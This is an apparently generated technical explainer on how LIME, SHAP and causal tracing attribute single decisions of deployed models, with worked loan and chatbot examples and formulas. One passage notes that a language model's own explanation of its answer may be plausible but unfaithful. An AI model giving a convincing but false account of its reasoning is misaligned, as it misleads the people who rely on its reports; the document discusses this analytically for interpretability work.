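# SHAP, LIME and causal tracing for explaining individual model decisions in production

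## What does it mean to ask why a model made one decision?

SHAP, LIME and causal tracing are interpretability methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Causal tracing replaces some of the intermediate numbers inside a neural network and measures how the output changes. Data science teams use such methods when someone disputes a deployed model's decision and nobody can explain it.

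Individual decisions are hard to explain because of how people build these models. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the training data, but normally leave the values of the parameters to be set by training. A developer can read every parameter and still not know how they combine to produce one person's refusal. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this as something of a paradox: a deep learning model is a closed, deterministic system, so anyone with access can trace its operations one by one and still not know whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

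Here are two invented examples of disputed model decisions. In the first, a bank refuses a woman a loan because its credit model estimated her risk of default at 0.31, and the bank refuses everyone above 0.20. The model used her income, existing debt, postcode, months at her current address and number of recent credit applications. She has never missed a payment, and she complains. In the second, a customer asks a travel company's chat assistant, which runs on a language model, where the Space Needle is. The assistant answers "Portland". The Space Needle is in Seattle, and the customer has already booked a hotel in Portland.

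### Inside the two models

The bank's model is a tree ensemble. A decision tree is a chain of tests on the inputs. For example, the first test might be whether debt is above 40 per cent of income and, if it is, the next might be whether the applicant has made more than three credit applications this year. Each answer selects the next test, and the last answer leads to a leaf, which holds a number. An analyst can read off the path through a single tree, but an ensemble combines the numbers from many trees. Gradient boosting, a common way to build an ensemble, adds trees one after another during training, and each new tree corrects part of the error that the earlier trees left.

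Reading off the path stops helping at that point. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced a fast, exact form of SHAP for tree models in *Explainable AI for Trees* and ran timing tests on models with 1,000 trees. A model of that size yields 1,000 paths for the refused applicant, and the same debt figure may raise the risk in one tree and lower it in another.

The travel company's model is a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is the token's hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them with two sorts of component. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens (in models that generate text, only from earlier ones), so that the state at "Needle" can come to include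 something about "Space". A feed-forward block then transforms the state at each token separately. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l* is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^l$ is the output of the attention heads and $f_i^l$ the output of the feed-forward block. Each layer adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those probabilities. "Portland" came out of that step.

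Activations are the numbers that a model's components produce while processing one input. They form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other, and causal tracing searches that grid.

### Three questions in one "why"

The bank's complaints officer, its regulator and its engineers may all ask why the model refused the applicant, but want different answers. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort the possible answers by whether they attribute an output to the model's inputs, its internal components or its training data. An attribution is a number that represents how much one input, component or training example contributed to the output.

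LIME and SHAP try to identify which inputs moved the output. Each gives a score to every feature, which is a single input such as a column of the bank's table or a word of the customer's message. For the refusal, debt might get a large positive score and income a small negative one. For the wrong answer, "Space" and "Needle" would probably get the highest scores. That would be correct but not very useful, since it was already clear that the answer depended on the landmark in the question.

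Asking why a model made one decision can mean asking which internal states carried the effect of the input to the output. Causal tracing addresses this question, which matters because the same input can lead to the same output by different routes. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may pass through an internal representation of toxicity, or through something that merely tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. They expect a model that uses the representation of toxicity to behave much more reliably on new requests. Scores for the input words alone may not distinguish the two routes.

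Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the hidden states that matter when a model recalls a fact, such as one about the Space Needle. The method intervenes on the numbers inside one network. It is unrelated to tracing in software engineering, which means following a request from one service to the next through logs.

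Asking why a model made one decision can mean asking what upstream caused it, whether in the data, code or training. A script may have written missing debts as 99,999, or the assistant's search component may have fetched a page about Portland, a fault that tracing the request through the software would catch. LIME, SHAP and causal tracing can't answer this question because they take the model and its input as given. For training data, Zhang and colleagues describe a separate family of methods. The simplest is to remove one training example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, which requires a full retraining for each example. Influence functions estimate the same change from gradients, without retraining. Finding causes outside the training data is ordinary root-cause analysis.

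An investigator can still use input scores to decide where to start the upstream search. Zednik discusses a loan model whose risk output is inappropriately high. A wrongly formatted date of birth with a high score is more likely to be the cause than a misspelled surname with a low one. He also argues that different people need different explanations. The applicant needs to know which facts about her affected the decision, while an examiner needs to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Engineers who have to change the model's behaviour need to know about its internal variables.

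Zhang and colleagues warn against using only one type of explanation. Input scores might show no reliance on a sensitive feature even when an analysis of the model's components finds neurons that encode a biased pattern. They present this as a possibility, not an experimental result. Because it could happen, SHAP scores that show no such reliance would be weak grounds for telling a regulator that the bank's model is free of bias.

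The word "feature" has two meanings here. LIME and SHAP score features in the sense of inputs. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies the insides of networks, Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property that a model encodes in its activations. For the input "dog", such properties might include "animal" and "has four legs".

### One decision, compared with what?

All the questions so far concern one output, and explanations that answer them are called local. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who asks for the reason. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. A typical global question, according to *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024), is which features matter most across all the model's predictions.

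A global explanation can mislead in a dispute over one case. Lundberg and colleagues modelled the risk of death for 14,407 people from 79 features. By examining many local explanations together, they found risk factors that affected few people but affected them strongly. A ranking by average importance can place such a factor near the bottom. If the refused applicant is one of the bank's few customers with a very short address history, the bank's chart of globally important features may not show why the model refused her.

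Even a local question is incomplete until someone specifies what to compare the outcome with. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. He calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. In his example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

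The refusal has at least three foils, which follow a classification that Miller takes from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber:

- Why did the bank refuse her rather than approve her?
- Why did it refuse her when it approved her brother, who has the same debt?
- Why did it refuse her in June when it approved her in March?

"High debt" may answer the first of these questions, but it cannot answer the one about her brother. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts the philosopher Lipton's rule that an answer must cite a causal difference between the two cases, such as four recent credit applications in her file and none in his. If the bank replaced the model in April, the difference from March may have nothing to do with her file. The wrong answer about the Space Needle also raises two questions. Asking why the assistant said Portland rather than Seattle concerns two competing tokens, while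 asking why it said Portland rather than admitting ignorance concerns why it named a city at all.

Van Bouwel and Weber argue that some why-questions have no foil. They say people ask these questions, typically out of curiosity, to learn the whole causal chain behind a plain fact. That may be right in general, but it matters little for incident work, where a complaint nearly always starts from an outcome that somebody expected and did not get. A foil also narrows the investigation to what differs between two cases, so the investigator can ignore the causes they share.

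SHAP, LIME and causal tracing each rely on a comparison, even if nobody chose it carefully. SHAP fills in the features it treats as absent with values from background data, a set of reference rows. LIME compares the input with altered copies of itself. Causal tracing compares a clean run on the original input with a corrupted run on a version altered so that the original output is lost. If a team computes a rejected applicant's SHAP scores against all past applicants, the scores explain why her predicted risk differs from the average. If she asked why she was not approved, the relevant comparison is with approved applicants, and those scores could differ. When a report omits the reference group, readers have to guess which comparison the scores are based on.

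A foil is also different from a recommended change. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, with counterfactual ones, which give a minimal change to the input that would change the outcome. "With 3,000 less debt you would have passed" is counterfactual. It may be what the applicant most wants to hear, but it does not explain why her brother got the loan.

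### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bank's analyst runs one of these methods, gets "high debt" at the top of the list, and shows it to a loan officer, who finds it sensible. The officer's agreement is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but it may not be faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. If the model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, "high debt" is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation, because nothing about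 it prompts anyone to check.

Human approval therefore cannot serve as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because they learn that highlighted punctuation means an error, yet the highlights have no connection with how the model processed the text.

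Researchers test faithfulness indirectly instead, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests to three assumptions:

1. Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. So where the explanation is itself a small model, it should reproduce the decisions of the large one.
2. A model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning on them is similar. So similar cases with similar outputs should receive similar explanations.
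3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. So erasing the top-scored parts should change the output, and erasing the bottom-scored parts should not.

They do not necessarily endorse the last of these, and the small tree above shows why, since debt and recent applications act together in it. The tests can also refute an explanation with a single counterexample, but no practical number of passes can prove that an explanation is good. The problem remains open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, observes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that verdicts on faithfulness can vary between tasks and models.

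If an investigator asks the chat assistant why it answered "Portland", it will produce a fluent reason, but that reason is more generated text and has to be checked like any other explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers favour plausibility. It also conjectures that training on human feedback may make them less faithful, but the assistant's reason needs checking whether or not that is true.

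Research on hallucination also uses "faithfulness" in an unrelated sense. There it often means how well an output sticks to what the user supplied, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. An assistant that repeats a customer's document perfectly is faithful in this sense, but it can still give a false account of how it arrived at its answer.

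Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever exist. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and on some inputs it will depart from what the model did. They propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for a given model and task, or for a region of inputs as small as a single input. Faithfulness on the single input is what matters in a dispute, because a method may describe the bank's model well for nearly all its applicants and badly for the one who complained.

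## What do LIME's weights measure?

A LIME weight is a coefficient in a local surrogate, a simple model that LIME fits to altered copies of the input. Its meaning depends on how the software makes those copies and how much each one counts in the fit. With the default settings for tables, the copies are much less close to the input than the word "local" in LIME's full name suggests.

### From altered copies to coefficients

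*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that requires only the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs. Suppose an investigator wants to know which words in "Where is the Space Needle?" led the travel assistant to answer "Portland". The investigator takes the probability of "Portland" as the output to explain.

1. LIME writes the question as five ones, one for each word, and makes altered copies by switching random ones to zero. The copy (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) stands for "Where is the Needle?"
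2. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of "Portland".
3. It gives each copy a proximity weight, which is larger for copies closer to the original question.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, using only a few of the words.
5. It reports that linear model's coefficients.

In symbols, the explanation of an input *x* is

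$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *f* is the model being explained, and the surrogate *g* comes from a family *G* of simple models, in this case linear ones. Each altered copy has two forms: *z* is the text given to the model, and *z′* is the row of ones and zeros given to the surrogate. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs, and the proximity weight $\pi_x(z)$ makes errors on nearby copies count more. *D* is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. KernelSHAP, one way of computing SHAP values, solves the same kind of regression with different weights.

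The last term, Ω(*g*), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate that uses more than *K* words, which rules such surrogates out. Trying every set of *K* words would take too long, so they choose the words with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients by ordinary least squares.

### Altering tables, text and images

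The LIME package's defaults, according to the LIME documentation's *lime package* page, differ by type of data:

| Data | What LIME alters | Copies per explanation | Kernel width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Values in columns | 5,000 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Text | Words | 5,000 | 25 |
| Images | Patches of similar pixels | 1,000 | 0.25 |

These defaults are old, since the newest release of the *lime* package dates from June 2020, according to piwheels. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies in their own simulated experiments.

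For text, LIME makes altered copies of the input by deleting words. The textbook chapter *LIME* applies this to a spam filter that gave the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. In the altered copies that the chapter lists, the probability fell to 0.17 whenever "channel!" was missing and stayed at 0.99 otherwise, so "channel!" received a large coefficient. For a harmless comment, "PSY is a good guy", every coefficient was zero because no deletion changed the predicted class. The filter presumably passed that comment because it lacked words like "channel", but the LIME package scores only words that are present.

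By default, the LIME package deletes every occurrence of a word at once. The documentation recommends scoring each position separately if the model uses word order, as a transformer does. With that setting, the package replaces each deleted word with a placeholder instead of closing the gap.

Changing a single pixel rarely affects an image classifier, so LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and replaces some of them with a single colour, usually grey. The choice of colour affects the weights. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that, for a linear model, a patch already close to the replacement colour gets a coefficient near zero, however heavily the model weights those pixels, because replacing the patch barely changes the image.

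Tables need a different approach because there is no obvious way to delete a debt. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the package's default treatment of numerical columns. The package splits each column into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training rows. To make a copy, it picks a quartile at random for each column and draws a value from within it. For each column, the surrogate receives a one if the copy falls in the same quartile as the real applicant and a zero otherwise. LIME's output for the bank would therefore read "debt above 18,000" and not just "debt". The package draws each column independently, so some copies may combine values that no real applicant has.

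### How the neighbourhood can reverse a sign

The kernel width decides how far away a copy can be and still influence the surrogate. A model with a single input shows how much can depend on it. Let the model be *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − 3*x* and the disputed input *x* = 0. At that point the curve is falling, with a slope of −3. Now fit a least-squares line to points spread uniformly over the range from −*a* to *a*. Its slope works out as 3*a*²/5 − 3, which gives these results:

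| Range of points | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2.4 | 0.99 |
| −2.24 to 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 to 3 | +2.4 | 0.51 |
| −10 to 10 | +57 | 0.83 |

R² is the share of the variation in the model's output that the line accounts for. An investigator using the narrowest range would report that *x* lowers the output, and one using the range from −3 to 3 would report that *x* raises it by the same amount. Each would be right about their own range. All four lines match the model's output exactly at the disputed point, *x* = 0, so the match there does not help to choose between them.

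LIME's kernel fades out gradually instead of cutting off at a fixed distance, but the weights still depend on its width. The *LIME* chapter fits three surrogates to one prediction with three kernel widths, and a feature's effect can come out as negative, positive or absent. It calls the choice of neighbourhood the method's biggest problem, and its best advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense. That advice is risky in a dispute, because an explanation can make sense to the analyst without accurately describing the model.

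Garreau and von Luxburg found sign changes too, in a model trained on data about wine. They still recommend a large width, because all the coefficients shrink towards zero when the width is very small, and they consider the default satisfactory. In their formula, an invented applicant who falls outside the refused woman's quartile in *m* columns has a proximity weight of exp(−*m*/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. The documented default, 0.75 × √(number of columns), is so wide that an applicant who shares none of her quartiles has a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are, compared with 1 for an applicant who shares them all. The surrogate therefore compares her with something close to the bank's whole range of applicants.

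### What a coefficient licenses

For the default table settings, Garreau and von Luxburg derive the value that each coefficient approaches as the number of copies grows, assuming that the surrogate uses all the columns. Rearranged, their formula is a difference between two averages:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f \mid \text{column } j \text{ in the applicant's quartile}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f \mid \text{column } j \text{ in another quartile}\bigr]$$

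The subscript π means that the generated applicants are weighted by their proximity to the real one. If LIME gives "debt above 18,000" a coefficient of 0.09 for the refused applicant, the bank's analyst can say that, across the generated applicants, the model's estimated risk averaged 0.09 higher when debt was in the refused applicant's quartile than when it was in the other three.

The coefficient is not a slope, so the analyst can't say that each extra thousand of debt raises her risk by some amount. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), which analyzes a simplified version of LIME, did find coefficients roughly proportional to the model's partial derivatives, which are slopes, but it warned against reading much into their size. The coefficient also doesn't predict what would happen if she paid off 3,000. If she stayed in the same debt quartile, LIME would give her the same explanation as before,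 apart from sampling noise, even if the model now approved her.

Another applicant could fall in the same quartile as she does in all five columns but have an estimated risk of 0.19, just under the bank's limit. LIME's explanation of his approval would match its explanation of her refusal, so the bank could not use it to answer a complaint about why it had treated them differently.

A coefficient near zero is also ambiguous. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. So if LIME gives postcode a clearly nonzero coefficient over repeated runs, that is good evidence that the model uses postcode. But a feature the model uses can also get a coefficient near zero. In one of their experiments, they used LIME twice to explain a linear model's prediction for the same input, dividing each feature into four ranges and then into five.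 With five ranges, every coefficient fell to nearly zero, although the model used every feature. The input was in the middle range of each feature, and the effects of the higher and lower ranges cancelled out.

LIME has a further problem with tree models like the bank's. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on two features with a single bump in its output. LIME gave a large coefficient to one feature at points far from the bump, where the output was flat, because their values for that feature fell in the same range as the bump's. They expect such artefacts to be less visible in models with many features, where these alignments are less common.

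### What the fit score tells an investigator

The package returns an R² with every explanation, and an investigator should check it before reading the coefficients. A value near 1 means the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs well on the altered copies. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) treats an explanation with a value near 0 as unreliable, which seems right.

LIME's surrogate sometimes fits the model poorly. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes a rival method, measured an R² of 0.412 for LIME on one neural network and 0.983 for the best version of its own method. The comparison is not quite fair, because the paper tested each method on samples from that method's own neighbourhood. Still, an R² of 0.412 means that LIME's surrogate left more than half of the variation unexplained.

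A low score does not show why the surrogate fits poorly. The model may combine features in a way that no sum of separate effects can match, as when debt matters only for people with several recent credit applications. Another possible cause is that, with the default settings for tabular data, the surrogate receives only ones and zeros, so it misses any change in the output within a quartile. Some researchers replace the linear surrogate with a more flexible one. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, uses trees. A more flexible surrogate can fit better, but it no longer gives each feature a single coefficient.

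High scores can also mislead. The documentation for eli5, another Python package that implements LIME, warns that a high score may mean the generated data is too easy and uniform, or the neighbourhood is too small to be interesting. A neighbourhood that is too large can also score well. The line fitted to the cubic over −10 to 10 has an R² of 0.83, but its slope has the wrong sign at *x* = 0.

Two further checks take little effort. The analyst can compare the model's prediction for the original input with the surrogate's, which LIME also returns. If the surrogate predicts a risk of 0.16 for the woman whom the model scored at 0.31, its coefficients add up to an approval and can't explain why the bank refused her. The analyst can also test the surrogate on fresh points closer to her than most of LIME's copies. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses a similar test, measuring the error on 50,000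 synthetic samples within a set radius of the input.

### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful to the model, using models simple enough to check. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it had used. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. This is decent evidence that LIME finds the right features in simple text models, but the test did not measure whether its weights had the right size or sign.

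The LIME paper's best-known text experiment used posts from two internet newsgroups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. A classifier told the two groups apart with 94.0 per cent accuracy on test data. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

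The researchers then tested the classifier on 819 web pages from each class, and its accuracy was 57.3 per cent. A second classifier, trained after they had removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the newsgroup test data, at 88.6 per cent, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

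They then asked crowd workers, 100 for each experimental condition, to choose between the two after seeing explanations of a few predictions. Most chose correctly. LIME did better than a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time, but workers who saw that method's explanations also did well, so some of the benefit came from seeing any explanation. In a follow-up, workers with no training in machine learning marked words for deletion over three rounds. Each round took about 3.6 minutes per worker, and the retrained classifiers became more accurate on the web pages.

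In the smaller husky and wolf experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, then showed them the same ten with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

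The experiment had no comparison group, so part of the change may have come from seeing the same pictures twice. LIME was also well suited to showing this fault, because snow fills whole patches of a photograph and LIME can paint them over. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a fault that LIME would miss. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture.

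## What do SHAP values measure?

A SHAP value is one feature's share of the gap between a model's output for one input and its average output over the background data. The shares add up to the gap, whereas LIME's coefficients may add up to a prediction that differs from the model's. The size of the gap, and sometimes the ranking of the features, depends on the background data and the form of the output that the team chooses.

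### Turning a prediction into a game

The game-theory rule behind SHAP dates from 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose usefulness depends on who else is playing. The players join one at a time. Each gets credit for the amount by which the winnings rise when they join, and the credits are then averaged over every possible order of joining. If *C* is a group of players, or coalition, and *v*(*C*) is what that coalition wins, the Shapley value of player *i* is

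$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(M-|C|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *M* players. The bracket holds the amount that player *i* adds to coalition *C*. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of *C* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. A model trained on five columns can't run on two, so they needed a rule for the expected output when only some features are known. This rule is the value function. In the version that most SHAP software computes, the known features keep the applicant's values, each background row in turn supplies the rest, and *v*(*C*) is the average output:

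$$v(C)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\bigl(x_C,\,r^{(b)}_{\bar C}\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the applicant, $r^{(b)}$ is the *b*-th of *B* background rows, and $\bar C$ is the set of features outside *C*. When no features are known, *v*(∅) is the model's average output over the background data.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional expectation, which averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. They derive the formula above by assuming that the features are independent. When features are correlated, the two value functions can give different explanations.

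### A refusal worked in full

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, illustrate the filling-in of absent features with a loan model that uses payment history, savings and loan size. Suppose another lender has such a model and refuses anyone with an estimated risk of default above 0.50. An applicant with missed payments and few savings asks for a large loan, and the model puts his risk at 0.70. With P for payment history, S for savings and L for loan size, these invented figures give the value function for every coalition:

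| Known features | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| P | 0.30 |
| S | 0.35 |
| L | 0.25 |
| P, S | 0.55 |
| P, L | 0.40 |
| S, L | 0.45 |
| P, S, L | 0.70 |

The background average is 0.20, so SHAP has 0.50 to divide. Three features can join in six orders:

| Order | P adds | S adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, L | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| P, L, S | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| S, P, L | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
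| S, L, P | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| L, P, S | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| L, S, P | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.175** | **0.225** | **0.10** |

The averages are the SHAP values, and they add up to 0.50. Shapley's formula gives the same values without listing the orders. For payment history, the formula gives 0.10/3 + 0.20/6 + 0.15/6 + 0.25/3 = 0.175.

Payment history adds 0.10 when it joins first and 0.25 when it joins last, because missed payments add more to this model's output when savings are low or the loan is large. On their own, the three features add 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, for a total of 0.30. The other 0.20 comes from interactions between pairs of features. Payment history and savings together add 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and each of the other two pairs adds an extra 0.05. Shapley's rule splits each pair's extra equally between its two features, so payment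 history gets 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175.

A SHAP value combines a feature's own effect with its share of joint effects. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) defines SHAP interaction values, which separate each pair's joint effect from the features' individual effects. They are worth computing if an investigator suspects that two features caused a refusal only in combination.

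A SHAP value also doesn't predict what would happen if a feature changed. Replacing only this applicant's payment history with background values would lower his expected risk from 0.70 to 0.45, a drop of 0.25, but the SHAP value for payment history is 0.175. The sign can also mislead. For a user study, Lundberg and Lee made up a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Starting from neither symptom, adding the first raises the score by 5 and adding the second lowers it by 3. Averaged over both orders, each symptom gets a SHAP value of +1 for a patient with both. Yet curing that patient's cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

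### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four axioms, which Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, list under slightly different names:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the whole gap, *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
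- **Linearity:** if one game is the sum of two others, a feature's value in it is the sum of its values in those two.

SHAP values add up to the gap between the model's output and the baseline. An investigator relies on this property, called efficiency, when reporting that low savings account for 45 per cent of the gap. Efficiency also helps check the software, because if the values don't add up, something has gone wrong. But it doesn't show that the values are faithful to the model, because they would add up even if the team had loaded the wrong background data.

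The null-player axiom matters when someone asks whether the model used a particular feature, such as the applicant's sex. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model ignores gets exactly zero if reference rows fill in the absent features without regard to the known ones. Under that value function, a clearly nonzero value shows that the model uses the feature. (With the conditional expectation, a feature that the model ignores can get a share because it is correlated with one that the model uses.)

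As with LIME, a feature's value can be near zero even when the model uses that feature. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background mean. Anyone whose income equals that mean therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however large the weight.

In an example from Merrick and Taly, a removals company's model gives men a hiring score of 1 and women a score of 0, and 90 per cent of the background applicants are men. The average score is therefore 0.90, so KernelSHAP assigns a male applicant's sex a value of only 0.10 and a rejected woman's sex a value of −0.90. An auditor who examined only successful applications could conclude that sex hardly mattered.

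A second model in the same paper hires only men who are good lifters. Both conditions are equally necessary, yet a man who is a good lifter gets 0.05 for his sex and 0.45 for his lifting. This doesn't break the symmetry axiom, which requires equal values only for features that add the same amount to every coalition. Here the features add different amounts because men are more common than good lifters in the background data. The ranking therefore reflects how unusual the applicant's values are as well as how the model uses them.

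Linearity is mainly useful for computation, because it lets software explain each tree of an ensemble separately and add the results. It also means that a SHAP value computed against 500 background rows is the average of the 500 values computed using each row alone.

Lundberg and Lee prove uniqueness from a different set of properties. The most distinctive is consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's value must not fall. Lundberg and colleagues show that a simpler method for explaining trees violates this requirement. Their first tree gives a risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. The second adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more. With equal numbers of patients in each leaf, the SHAP value of cough for a patient with both symptoms rises from 30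 to 35. The simpler method credits features only in the order the tree tests them, and its score for cough falls from 40 to 25 because the second tree tests cough before fever. The `shap` package still offers that method as a fast approximation, so a team should check that it is off.

When Lundberg and colleagues showed the first tree to 34 crowd workers, the most common answer was to split the credit equally, as SHAP does. This suggests that people find the rule fair, but it does not test whether SHAP values are faithful to the model.

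These guarantees apply to one fixed value function. Merrick and Taly found that several methods based on Shapley values gave clearly different attributions for the same prediction, even when computed exactly, because each method used a different value function.

### KernelSHAP

Three features form eight coalitions, but twenty form more than a million. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of coalitions and works with any model that an investigator can query:

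1. It draws coalitions at random and writes each as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every known feature.
2. For each coalition, it fills in the absent features from the background data, runs the model and averages the outputs.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts those averages from the ones and zeros, with a weight on each coalition.
4. It reports the coefficients.

Unlike LIME's regression, this one has no penalty for complexity. The weight on a coalition depends only on its size:

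$$\pi(C)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|C|}\,|C|\,(M-|C|)}$$

LIME gives less weight to samples farther from the input being explained, while KernelSHAP gives the most weight to coalitions (sets of known features) that contain almost all or almost none of the features. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has about 1,700 times the weight of a coalition of seven. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fitted model must exactly match the average prediction on the background data when no features are known and the prediction being explained when all are known.

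For the refusal above, all six partial coalitions have the same weight, and the regression returns 0.175, 0.225 and 0.10. It overshoots every partial coalition by between 0.05 and 0.075. For example, it predicts 0.375 when only payment history is known, but the true value is 0.30. The regression is linear, so it cannot reproduce the joint effects and spreads them across the features instead. KernelSHAP's exact match at the disputed prediction therefore does not show that the model being explained is additive.

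Because KernelSHAP usually samples both coalitions and background rows, its values can change from one run to the next.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values without sampling coalitions when the model is a tree or a sum of trees, like the bank's credit model. The values are exact for a specified value function, and the `shap` package offers two such functions.

The path-dependent version needs no separate background data. It follows the applicant's branch at a split on a known feature, but if the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that took each. Suppose debt is absent, 30 per cent of training rows took the high-debt branch, and the applicant's other features lead to a risk of 0.50 on that branch and 0.10 on the other. The expected risk is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.22. Lundberg and colleagues avoid repeating this for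 every coalition by tracking, in one pass through the tree, what proportion of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf.

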